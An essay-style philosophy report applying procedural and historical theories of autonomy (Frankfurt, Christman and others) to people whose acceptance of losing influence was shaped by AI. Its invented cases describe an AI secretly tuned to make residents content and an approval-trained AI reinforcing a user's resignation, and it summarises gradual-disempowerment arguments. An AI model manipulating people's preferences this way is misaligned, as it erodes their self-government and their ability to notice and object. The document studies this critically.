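# Procedural and historical theories of autonomy for preferences shaped by AI

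## What it means for a preference to be one's own

Personal autonomy is self-government by an individual. On the usual definition, a person is autonomous when the motives she acts on are in some sense her own, and philosophers mostly dispute what that sense is. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers all influence what people want, but a taste for one's grandmother's cooking is still one's own. Other causes do seem to make a person's motives less her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every theory of autonomy tries to separate the causes that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine it, but they disagree about why.

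AI systems are now among the causes of people's preferences. In this report, *shaping* means any effect of an AI system on what a person wants or values, whether or not anyone intended it, and *influence* means people's own power over the decisions that affect them. Shaping may help bring people to accept having less influence over their lives and institutions. If it does, is that acceptance their own?

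### Why the origin of a preference matters

People's acceptance of an arrangement normally counts in its favour. A patient's consent distinguishes surgery from assault, and economists commonly judge a policy by how far it gives people what they want. Both practices rely on people's existing preferences and mostly ignore where they came from. This works unless the arrangement being judged produced those preferences.

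In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of a just arrangement when those wants may come from a process that pre-empted the choice. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If only his wants matter, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour because he was sure he would never get any, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

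Bernard Williams made a political version of the point, which he called the Critical Theory Principle. As Aytac (2021) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, a state owes its subjects a justification of its power. Their acceptance of the justification does not count if the state's coercive power produced that acceptance, for example by indoctrination through compulsory schooling, because the justification would then be circular. Aytac objects that the principle covers too many cases. Some people accept a state's account of itself because its power over a third group supports their own social identity, even though nobody has dominated them. This is a fair objection to using the principle to detect domination, but it does not make their acceptance evidence that the state's power is justified. Aytac in fact classes the principle as a rule about how people ought to form beliefs.

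Recent writing applies the same idea to conversational AI. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, holds that if a decision was never the user's, no amount of information makes it consent. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a human-like AI system could bring this about without saying anything false, by making warm recommendations, presenting an option as the caring one, and gently repeating itself. Because the user does not feel pressured, she does not resist, so her apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI system induced from the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, which the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. These claims are plausible, but each assumes a distinction between decisions that are the user's and decisions that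 are not, and we need a theory of autonomy to make that distinction.

A preference can be a person's own and still rest on bad information or favour an arrangement that wrongs somebody else. If the preference isn't their own, it doesn't follow that the arrangement is bad, only that their preference is no longer a reason to think it acceptable.

Discounting people's preferences too freely also risks paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that undue paternalism fails to respect autonomy because overriding a person for her own good implies that she cannot judge that good for herself. Anyone who dismisses a stranger's contentment because an AI system helped to produce it should be able to explain what was wrong with how the system did so.

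### Losing influence by small steps

The preference at issue here is for having less influence, and the best-known argument that people could lose a great deal of it is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Firms pay wages, which people can spend. States need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who can refuse an order. Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruins those who hold it tends to die out. If AI systems come to do this work better and more cheaply, people will no longer be needed and will lose the leverage that came from being needed. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, because each firm or ministry that hands over a task follows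 its own incentives, and those that hold back lose ground to those that don't. A loss of influence in one system also spreads to the others, as when companies spend what they earn from AI on shaping policy and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues think could be permanent and could even end in extinction.

This hypothesis is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. But the question about preferences does not depend on the worst outcome. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder one, "relative disempowerment", in which the economy grows, crime falls, public services improve and elections still take place, while citizens become less and less able to steer any of it. People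 could live well in such a society and could quite easily approve of it.

Kulveit and colleagues define a society's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want, but they note that culture shapes what humans want. By this definition, a society whose members had lost their influence and stopped wanting it could count as well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That reply is much weaker when people are comfortable than when they go hungry, because the remaining complaint in that case is that humanity can no longer direct resources toward its chosen ends, and these people have not chosen to direct them.

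Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop mattering, but not when they lose power through culture, because they experience that loss as a change in what they want. Sahoo infers that safeguards that depend on people objecting, such as public consultations, boycotts and elections, will be insufficient. That may be right, but honest persuasion also changes what people want, and a town that decided to hand over its budget after careful thought may look the same from outside as one that was lulled into it.

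In a hypothetical case, the residents of Mara's town argue over the yearly budget at open meetings, and she speaks at every one. Ten years later, an AI system sets the budget, the meetings have stopped, and she prefers it that way. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, raises the general question of how a concept of choice can explain "the choice not to choose".

### Competence, authenticity and the kinds of theory

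Most accounts of autonomy have two parts, competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to reason and to control oneself, which includes freedom from debilitating illness and from systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns whether a desire or value is one's own. A competent person can have desires that are not her own. For example, a clear-headed woman who plans well and keeps her resolutions might be pursuing an aim that a hypnotist gave her. Mara's case mainly raises doubts about authenticity, since nothing in the story suggests that she cannot think. Long reliance on an AI system could in principle weaken competence too. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a user who gradually stops working out her own reasons and consulting people who might disagree with her.

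Autonomy is also different from freedom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, freedom concerns whether a person can act and make her desires effective, while autonomy concerns whether the desires themselves are independent and authentic. A prisoner who longs to go home has a desire that is fully his own but cannot act on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly argues that disempowerment is not reducible to inauthenticity. So Mara's having less influence than before does not determine whether her liking for the change is her own.

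Theories of authenticity disagree first about whether the content of a preference matters. A procedural theory judges a preference by how the person formed or endorsed it and sets no limit on what it is a preference for. Many such theories rely on reflective endorsement, which means that the person approves of their own desire after considering it. These theories are attractive because they allow for differences between people. Someone who wants a life of obedience in a convent may have thought about it harder than someone who wants to be his own boss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* records a widely shared view that a correct theory must distinguish ruling oneself from ruling oneself *rightly*. A procedural theory also protects people from interference by those who merely dislike their choices.

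Substantive theories set further conditions on autonomy. Strong versions rule out preferences with certain contents, so a preference for being enslaved or subservient cannot be autonomous, however the person arrived at it. Weaker versions do not restrict content but require a certain attitude toward oneself, such as self-respect. Others require a certain social position. The philosopher Marina Oshana, for example, holds that an autonomous person must have real power over the choices that set the direction of her life.

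The standard test case is the philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. She seems entirely at peace with this. If wholehearted approval is enough for autonomy, she is autonomous, and many philosophers think this refutes the theory that implies it. Defenders of procedural theories answer that a theory on which she isn't autonomous will soon exclude any way of life the theorist finds distasteful. The same disagreement applies to Mara, who prefers to have less say. On a procedural theory, what she prefers doesn't affect whether the preference is her own, but on some substantive theories it could count heavily against the preference being hers.

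Theories also differ on whether a person's past affects her autonomy. On a time-slice theory, autonomy depends only on her present state of mind, so her upbringing is irrelevant. In the best-known version, Harry Frankfurt's, it depends on whether she wholeheartedly identifies with the desire that moves her. A recurring objection is the case of a hypnotist who implants both a desire and wholehearted approval of it. The victim has the state of mind the theory requires, but to most people she does not seem self-governing.

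A historical theory adds a requirement about how the preference came about. The requirement may be positive (for instance, she must at some point have reflected on the desire) or negative (she must not have been hypnotised into it). In the early version of John Christman's theory, a preference's autonomy depends on whether she resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted had she attended to it. Defenders of any historical theory have to explain which histories disqualify a preference, since nobody chooses the causes of their first desires. The division between historical and non-historical theories is independent of the one about content. Frankfurt and Christman are both proceduralists, but only Christman thinks the past matters.

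Finally, "autonomous" can describe a whole person or her relation to one desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who run their own lives in general but cannot control this one habit. Its feminist entry also discusses two proceduralists, Diana Meyers and Marilyn Friedman. Meyers argues that, conversely, a girl whose upbringing presents marriage as the only serious option may be skilled at deciding particular matters but lack autonomy over the larger question of what to do with her life. Friedman allows that a preference for subservience can pass the threshold of autonomy if it reflects what the person most deeply cares about, though she considers that person less autonomous than someone who rejects such norms. The question about Mara is primarily about one preference, and the answer need not change whether she is an autonomous person overall.

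The threshold can't be too high, either. Autonomy is tied to legal responsibility and equal political standing, so any workable notion of *basic* autonomy has to include most adults. A test of authenticity that disqualified nearly everyone's preferences would disqualify both Mara's old love of the meetings and her present indifference to them, and would give no reason to trust one over the other.

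### Five versions of the case

The story so far leaves out how Mara came to prefer the new arrangement. Here are four invented ways it could have happened, and a fifth version about her daughter.

- ARGUED. The AI system gave Mara accurate reasons on both sides, for keeping the meetings and for letting them go. She checked the reasons for herself and came down in favour of letting them go.
- STEERED. The system's operator secretly tuned it to make residents content. Mara has talked with it for years, has become content, and knows nothing of the tuning.
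- DRIFT. The system's developers trained it on residents' approval ratings. Mara felt some relief at not having to decide any more, and the system learned to confirm her in it, because people rate that kind of answer highly. Nobody aimed at this result. (Shaping that no person aimed at goes by the name of drift in general, too.)
- SHRUNKEN. The meetings had already lost their power before Mara changed her mind. She could still stand up and speak, but nothing anyone said there altered the budget, and in time she stopped wanting the meetings at all.
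- RAISED. Mara's daughter Ines has known nothing else. She never saw a meeting that mattered, and she prefers the system as well.

In every version, mother and daughter are capable adults, and each sincerely says, when asked, that she would rather leave the budget to the system. The budgets are also equally good in every version, so differences in results, such as the state of the roads, can't settle the matter.

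The conversations in STEERED and DRIFT could match word for word, in which case the two would differ only in whether some person wanted the outcome. The system also changed what Mara wants in ARGUED, so shaping alone can't be what makes a version troubling unless every good argument is troubling. In SHRUNKEN the system need never have spoken to her, since her preference changed because what she could achieve had changed. Her present attitude is much the same in all four versions, and insofar as it is, a time-slice theory implies that her preference is autonomous in all of them or in none. Her attitude does differ somewhat in ARGUED, where she can give reasons that she has checked, while in the other three she may be able to say little more than that she is happier.

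Ines differs from her mother in a way that no version of Mara's case reproduces. Mara once wanted the meetings, so her present preference replaced an earlier one at some moment, and we can compare the two. Ines had no earlier preference to give up, and she acquired whatever standards she would use to judge the arrangement while living under it.

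## The view that present endorsement is enough

The most direct way to find out whether Mara's liking for the new arrangement is her own is to ask what she thinks of it now. If she has noticed the preference, is content to have it and does not want to be rid of it, then it is hers according to Harry Frankfurt's time-slice theory, whatever anyone discovers about her conversations with the AI system. Frankfurt, an American philosopher, developed the theory from 1971 onwards, at first to explain what makes someone a person with free will. Philosophers of autonomy took it up because it explains how someone can have a desire that is not her own in the sense that matters.

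### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as to smoke or to go to a meeting. A *second-order desire* is a desire about a desire, such as the wish to want a cigarette less. People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, an actor preparing for a role may want to feel a craving for revenge without wanting to take any. A *second-order volition* is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that actually moves one to act or, as Frankfurt puts it, be one's will.

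Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. It does whatever its strongest impulse makes it do and does not care which impulse that is. Small children are like this, and he thinks other animals are too. A wanton can still behave intelligently, like the insect in Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005) that dodges his hand without ever making up its mind.

The hierarchy distinguishes two kinds of drug addict. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he sides with the wish to abstain. When he takes the drug, his craving moves him against his will. The willing addict has an equally irresistible craving and is glad of it. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if a wish to abstain ever became stronger than his craving, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back. Neither man could have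 refused the drug. But the willing addict has made his will his own by endorsing it, so we may feel that he is to blame for taking the drug in a way that the unwilling addict is not, as Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*.

Frankfurt does not conclude that the willing addict has free will, because the addict would have taken the drug whatever he thought about it. His will matches his wishes only by "a happy chance", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes. On this view, a desire can be someone's own even if he could not have got rid of it. Likewise, if the AI system had made Mara's contentment so strong that she could not get rid of it, that alone would not count against its being hers.

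In later work Frankfurt relied less on desires about desires and more on *wholeheartedness* and *caring*. A wholehearted person is not divided about which of her desires she wants to be moved by. Caring about something means treating it as important to oneself, which is more than wanting it. Some cares limit what a person can bring herself to do. Frankfurt calls this *volitional necessity* and regards it as the best indication of where a person stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* recounts his example of a mother who concludes that it would be best to give her child up for adoption, but puts her need for the child first and may be glad that she did.

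### Judgments, plans and independence

The mother's case separates Frankfurt from Gary Watson, another American philosopher, who proposed in 1975 that a person's point of view consists of her judgments about which actions are worth performing. This helps with a question that Frankfurt's early account left open, which is why a desire about desires should have more authority than the desires it is about. A judgment that something is worth doing is at least a different kind of thing from a craving. But the mother acts against her judgment without seeming to be at the mercy of an alien force. The two accounts could easily disagree about Mara. She might be quite at ease with leaving the budget to the system and still say, if asked, that townspeople ought to decide how to spend their own money. Frankfurt could count her ease as her own, whereas Watson would go by her judgment.

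Michael Bratman's account adds that a person's motives should fit with the plans and policies that hold her life together over months and years. Bratman also analyses identifying with a desire as deciding to treat it as a reason for acting, an idea that Talbert takes up. On an account like this, Mara's preference would be her own if, in thinking about the budget, she had a settled policy of giving weight to her liking for free evenings and none to a twinge of regret on the old meeting night. This requirement excludes passing moods but not much else, since a policy can have any origin that a desire can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the opposite objection, that the account can be too strict, since a person may govern herself perfectly well at the moment she abandons her plans.

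In 1976 Gerald Dworkin argued that someone who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if others have influenced him so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". Philosophers call the absence of such influence *procedural independence*. Because Dworkin required it, his theory was no longer only about the person's present state of mind, but also about how his motives arose. But Dworkin's wording assumes what it should explain. We can't use it to decide whether Mara's choice is her own, because we would already have to know whether to think of it as hers.

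By 1988 Dworkin had dropped the requirement that a person identify with her motives. He required instead that she be able to alter her preferences in the light of uncompelled reflection and to make them effective in her actions. It isn't obvious from Mara's contentment whether she has the first ability. In every version of her case, it is doubtful that she has the second, because wanting the meetings again would not bring them back.

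### Why the past might not matter

Aristotle thought that people are partly responsible for their characters because their own voluntary acts helped to form their habits. But those acts came from earlier inclinations, which came from parents, temperament and luck, so nobody, including Mara, could meet a demand to have created her character entirely by herself. Frankfurt thinks responsibility for character depends instead on whether a person now takes responsibility for what she finds in herself, by accepting some of it and rejecting the rest. Mara can do this whether or not she caused what she finds. Similarly, a man who cultivated a cruel wit in his youth can renounce it and sincerely struggle against it. He is still answerable for having started, but if he now says something cruel despite that struggle, he does so against his will.

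Like other procedural theories, Frankfurt's respects unusual lives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person's higher-order attitudes need not be especially rational or well informed to make her autonomous. Frankfurt doubts that anyone could fully justify a way of life. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Reasons of Love*, he thinks that people need only understand what they really care about and be confident in caring about it. If Mara had to prove that her indifference was reasonable before it counted as hers, enthusiasts for local democracy ought to have to prove the same about their enthusiasm, and most of them would find that hard too.

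The view also has a practical advantage, since nobody has to investigate Mara's past, which would be intrusive and might well be inconclusive. And two residents who now think and feel exactly alike get the same verdict, where a historical theory might accept one and reject the other because of events that neither remembers. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, illustrates the dispute with a comparison. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so two burns that look identical can differ in this respect, but whether two things are the same size doesn't depend on their histories. McKenna is writing about free will and moral responsibility, but the comparison works for ownership too. On Frankfurt's view, whether a desire is mine is more like size, because it depends on whether I endorse the desire now and not on how I came to have it.

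The past can still matter on this view. McKenna compares two equally drunk drivers, one who chose to drink and one who was force-fed tequila. Only the first is responsible for crashing, and McKenna thinks any credible theory, including Frankfurt's, should allow for this by letting a later act inherit its status from an earlier free one. If Mara had asked the system to talk her out of caring about the meetings, her contentment might inherit some of its status from that request, but she makes no such request in any of the five versions.

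Talbert supports ignoring history with an argument about blame. If you knowingly hurt me for the sake of some trivial pleasure, I learn how little my interests matter to you, and I can resent that without knowing how you came to be that way. This seems right about blame, but it is less clear that it helps with Mara, because we want to know whether her acceptance counts in favour of the arrangement, not whether to resent her. The cause of her acceptance is relevant to that, just as the cause of the fox's opinion of the grapes was. Frankfurt could therefore be right about responsibility, and it would still be an open question whether his test should decide whose contentment to take at face value.

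### What counts as identifying with a desire

Identifying with a desire could mean acknowledging that it is part of oneself or approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that neither definition is adequate. Acknowledgement is too weak because an addiction can still be an imposition on an addict who admits that it is part of him. Requiring approval would be too strong, since people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs, such as irritability in a man who wishes he were more patient.

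Frankfurt later described something in between. To identify with a desire is to accept it, to be willing for it to represent what one really wants. People may do this with warm approval or "in weary resignation". He thinks they mostly do it without noticing, because acceptance is the mind's default condition and rejecting a desire takes effort. He imagines being struck, out of nowhere, by a desire to kill his beloved son. The desire is real, but he rejects it, so in his view it gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs.

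This is a fair answer to the charge of ambiguity, but it sets a low standard for identification. If weary resignation is enough, a person who has given up can count as identifying with what she has settled for.

It is also doubtful that people can disown a desire just by rejecting it. Talbert describes someone who neglects an obligation for a trivial pastime while disapproving of its hold on him. He still seems blameworthy. Watson has suggested that such desires seduce us more than they overpower us, and seduction needs some cooperation. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, imagines a student who is jealous of a rival's grade, disowns the jealousy and offers congratulations. He may mainly want to look like a good loser, in which case the desire he disowned reveals more about him than the one he adopted. David Velleman makes a similar point about the Rat Man,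 a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the man became ill because he tried to dissociate himself from the hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that the patient had hidden a desire from his own consciousness, which externalising a desire does not require. That is true, but people can still be wrong about which of their conscious desires are theirs. If Mara felt a flash of anger at having lost her say and dismissed it as not really her, she might be mistaken.

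### The regress of higher orders

Suppose Mara endorses her preference for leaving the budget to the system. Her endorsement is another attitude, which raises the question of what makes that attitude hers. If the answer is that she endorses it too, the same question arises about the new endorsement. Either the series never ends, or it stops somewhere and a defender of the view has to explain why it stops there.

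In 1971 Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively to a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson called this arbitrary because it seemed to be a refusal to consider any further orders. Frankfurt conceded, as Peeters recounts, that his account had been obscure, but he denied that stopping must be arbitrary. He compared it to checking arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the sum, and then check the check. Once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, she can stop without being arbitrary. Likewise, a person can stop reflecting when no conflict or doubt remains, and Frankfurt thought that by deciding at that point she makes the desire fully her own.

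But deciding is something a person does, so one can ask what makes the decision hers. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) Frankfurt replaced decision with *satisfaction*, which he defined as a state of the whole mind that consists only in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". This stops the regress, because satisfaction isn't a further attitude that the person would also have to endorse.

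Peeters objects that satisfaction is too passive to fit Frankfurt's own idea that a person takes an active part in forming her will. The objection has some force, but Frankfurt does require some reflection. In the later lectures, he says a person must at some point have stepped back from her experience and formed some view of it, though she may do this while busy with other things and without being fully aware of it.

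A more serious worry is that a person can have no inclination to change for several different reasons. She may have examined herself carefully and found nothing to object to, she may be tired, or her objections may have been worn down. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Marilyn Friedman and Diana Meyers, argue that if someone is manipulated or oppressed, her reflective judgments about herself may be as tainted as her everyday choices. Frankfurt has explained how the questions can come to an end, but not why the view that remains should count as the person's own.

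The best candidate in the encyclopedia's other entry, on personal autonomy, for an attitude that nobody could disown is the desire to determine one's own motives. But if everyone has that desire, it plays a part in everything they do, even when they fail to govern themselves, so it cannot distinguish those failures from self-government.

### When someone else produced the endorsement

The philosopher Robert Kane tests Frankfurt's view on the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in a passage that McKenna quotes. Its members can do whatever they want, nobody coerces or punishes them, and they are satisfied with themselves. Their founder calls the place the freest on earth and openly says that he has had everyone conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. They lack nothing by Frankfurt's standard, but Kane says that their wills are not their own, because other people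 created their purposes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza generalize the objection. A theory that asks only whether a person's desires fit her higher-order attitudes allows any process to produce the fit, including brainwashing.

Frankfurt accepts this. Don Locke had imagined a devil or a neurologist arranging someone's mind to meet Frankfurt's conditions. Frankfurt replied in 1975 that the causes of a person's identification are irrelevant both to whether he acts freely and to whether he is responsible. In his 2002 reply to Fischer, he wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On his view, if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be morally responsible for the choices it led to. It would make no difference whether the causes were natural or designed by another human being, since circumstances beyond our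 control form all of us anyway.

He does add one condition, that the person's desires must be reasonably well integrated with the rest of his mind, or else they are not genuinely his. This excludes a single stray craving planted by a hypnotist, but a manipulator who rebuilds the whole personality will meet the condition more easily than a less thorough one.

McKenna calls an answer like Frankfurt's a *hard-line* reply. It admits that there may be no relevant difference between the manipulated person and the rest of us, and concludes that she too is free and responsible. A *soft-line* reply finds such a difference. Frankfurt must deny something that seems obvious to most people, that the manipulator wronged her by leaving her with desires that weren't hers. He can still say that the manipulator did wrong in other ways, such as by lying to her or treating her as material. Alfred Mele designed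 his case of Beth, a philosopher whose dean has her brainwashed into loving overwork, to show that this consequence of Frankfurt's view is unacceptable.

Preferences like Mara's raise a further problem for this view. *It's Easy Being Free* observes that on views like Frankfurt's, a person at odds with her own desires can become free by changing either the desires or her attitude to them. If it doesn't matter how an attitude came about, somebody else can change her attitude for her. For example, a resident might prefer the convenience of the new system but hate herself for preferring it. The operator could help her to stop preferring it, or could quietly remove the self-reproach, and either way she would end up with an attitude that Frankfurt counts as fully her own. People who gain from an arrangement could thus manufacture the endorsement that they then cite in its favour. A defender of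 Frankfurt can consistently reply that a preference may be someone's own and still be poor evidence for the arrangement it favours, but then we need another theory to determine which preferences are good evidence.

### The five versions

On Frankfurt's test, the verdict on each version depends on Mara's state of mind at the end. In ARGUED she has thought the matter through and is content with the result, so the preference is hers. The accurate reasons she checked matter only in so far as they settled her mind. STEERED gets the same verdict if her contentment is wholehearted and fits with the other things she cares about, and years of conversation with the system have probably worn away anything that didn't fit. DRIFT must then pass as well, because Frankfurt expressly treats natural causes and deliberate designs alike. In DRIFT the system took part in Mara's reflection by confirming her relief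 whenever she voiced it, but on his view this makes no difference because it concerns only where her endorsement came from.

Dworkin's 1976 condition would probably exclude STEERED, where somebody secretly exercised a decisive influence. Its implications for DRIFT are unclear, because he wrote of influence "by others" and nobody in that case was trying to influence Mara in this direction.

In SHRUNKEN, the accounts can give different answers about whether Mara's preference is her own. If she wearily accepted that speaking at meetings had become pointless, it is hers on Frankfurt's account, because he counts weary resignation as enough. For Watson, it depends on whether she has come to think that the meetings weren't worth having or has merely stopped wanting them. If she still judges that a town should set its own budget, her preference for the system conflicts with her values, and he would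 not count it as expressing her point of view. For Bratman, it depends on whether giving the loss no weight has become her settled policy.

Ines passes this test more easily than her mother does, because she had no earlier preference to give up and accepts the system by default. Her position is much like that of a child in Walden Two, except that it could have arisen without anyone planning it.

A particular kind of ambivalence could change the verdict in any of the five versions. Mara may want both a free evening and a say in the budget, and she is still wholehearted as long as she is clear about which desire she wants to act on. She is ambivalent in the relevant sense if she is divided about that too, ashamed on some days of her relief and on others of her nostalgia. Then neither her preference for the system nor her wish to have the meetings back would be fully her own, so Frankfurt's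 theory would give the town no reason to restore the meetings on her account. The theory also implies that Mara would have a weaker claim to her preference if she had heard excellent arguments and was still torn than if the operator had secretly made her serene about it.

Frankfurt would have Mara make up her mind. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal of a harmoniously unified self has a substantial drawback, and Mara's case suggests one. She has gained some free evenings and lost a say in how her town is run, and being torn may be the most accurate response. The system in DRIFT would tend to remove that ambivalence. Once her doubts had gone, Frankfurt's test would count her contentment as entirely her own.

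## Christman's test: whether a person would reject the history of her preference

One can apply Frankfurt's test to Mara without telling her anything about the AI system. On John Christman's theory, her preference is her own only if she would still accept it after learning how she came to have it. A bad history disqualifies the preference only if she would reject the preference because of that history.

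### The conditions of 1991

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) observes that hypnosis and subliminal messages change what a person wants without stopping her from doing what she wants. He thinks that requiring all her desires to fit together would not exclude such influences, because severe enough conditioning could make her whole life coherent.

His own conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes, concern how the desire developed. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

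- she attended to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it had she attended;
- her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Few people watch their own tastes form, so the result of the test usually depends on the "would not have resisted" clause. Minimal rationality only excludes glaring inconsistencies among her beliefs and requires her preferences to be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she prefers tea to milk. Christman deliberately doesn't require that there be good reasons for the desire, because there might be excellent reasons that she has never grasped, and those would have nothing to do with her governing herself.

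Christman also declines to list the processes that undermine autonomy. For any process a critic names, he says he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. To take a mild example, if a smoker chooses to be hypnotized, her new distaste for cigarettes seems to be her own doing, even if she did little reasoning to reach it.

This version of the test depends on whether Mara would have resisted while her preference was changing. In STEERED, she still cared about the meetings at that time and would very probably have stopped talking to the system if she had noticed what its operator was doing, so the contentment it produced is not her own.

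### From resisting the process to rejecting the result

People can dislike how they acquired a trait and still like the trait. Christman (1993) admitted this in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, where he said he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught him. Schnieder's (2012) German study of the theory, *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption*, gives two further cases. A believer condemns her strict religious upbringing but keeps the faith it gave her. A drug user freely chose to start, but now loathes his craving and cannot get rid of it. The 1991 conditions seem to get both cases wrong. The believer would have resisted her upbringing, but her faith still seems to be her own. The addict's craving no longer seems to be his, even though he resisted nothing at the time.

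According to Schnieder, Christman accepted the objection, which Mele among others had raised, that one shouldn't assess the process separately from the person's present attitude to its result. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) she therefore considers the trait itself, as she sees it now, in light of how it developed. The book sets out five conditions, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes in full:

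- She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the trait, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities.
- She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the trait and on her other basic motives.
- We imagine her reflecting on it critically and in a sustained way, under a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the process that produced it.
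- She would not then be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable account of her life.
- Nothing would distort this imagined reflection.

The first two conditions concern competence and the others authenticity. Christman calls his account of competence "clearly incomplete", but he intends the full set of conditions to be generally sufficient for autonomy. He applies them to a person's basic values and commitments, not to every passing want. Mara's liking for a free evening may be too slight to qualify. Her attitude to having a say in town government is more significant, since she used to speak at every meeting.

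Christman drops the older requirement that a person identify with her desires and requires instead that she not be alienated from them. He shares the complaint that identification is either too weak a condition or too strong. Alienation "involves feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". Christman's essay *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, which predates the book, describes the alienated person as feeling bad about the trait, acting on it half-heartedly, and experiencing it as an outside force that she wants to resist. Someone can fall well short of wholehearted approval without feeling any of this. Christman thinks that everyone has some inner conflict and that accepting it with a certain irony may even be healthy.

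Christman therefore handles Mara's case better than Frankfurt does if she is torn between relief and nostalgia. He could count both attitudes as hers, provided she doesn't want to be rid of either and can still give other people a reasonably settled account of herself.

Quante doubts that the word "alienation" removes the old ambiguity, because Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of *deep* alienation. If only the deep kind matters, a person fails the test only when her self-rejection nearly stops her from functioning, which makes the test very easy to pass. If milder kinds matter too, the test becomes about as demanding as the wholeheartedness that Christman wanted to avoid. Quante also objects that judging one of your own traits harshly is itself an exercise of autonomy, and that the harm comes from being unable to act or to change. Christman addresses this last point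 by holding that someone who feels alienated from a trait and cannot change it isn't autonomous with respect to it. But most of the cases that matter here lie between horror and warm approval, and he doesn't say where in that range a preference stops being one's own.

### What a person's life so far contributes

In the imagined reflection, the person deliberates from what Christman calls her *diachronic practical identity*, which is the set of commitments, memories and habits of judgment that she carries through time. He doesn't think there is one true self underneath them. She examines one trait at a time while relying on the rest of her outlook, since Christman doesn't expect anyone to step outside all her values at once. She considers whether the trait fits into an account of her life, including the part she has yet to live. The account must be coherent and acceptable, but it doesn't need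 a plot.

In Christman's answer to the regress that troubled Frankfurt, Mara's acceptance on reflection has authority because it expresses her settled character. For the same reason, the reflection must be sustained, which means she has to react in much the same way on different occasions and in different moods. If a resident disowned her contentment on the night she heard about the tuning but had forgotten the matter by the weekend, she would not have shown that the contentment was alien to her.

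As Schnieder quotes him, Christman requires only that a person's conception of how she acquired a value be consistent with "accepted evidence and known causal consequences". This is sensible in ordinary life, since nobody can trace all her values to their sources. But it causes trouble in STEERED, because if the operator hides the tuning well enough, Mara's account that she talked the question over for years and came round fits all the accepted evidence, even though it leaves out the tuning.

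One of Christman's examples supports a stricter reading. A woman is devoted to revolutionary activity only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, and she has suppressed the memory. He says that her autonomy is in question if she would disavow her devotion on learning this. So the true history matters even though she has no access to it. This is the better reading, since otherwise a manipulator could make a preference more authentic by destroying the records of how it was formed.

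### Whether merely imagined reflection is enough

Mara never has to do any of this reflection. A reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds that too permissive, because someone who had never wondered how to live could be fully autonomous on this account, so long as she would have been content with the results of wondering. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

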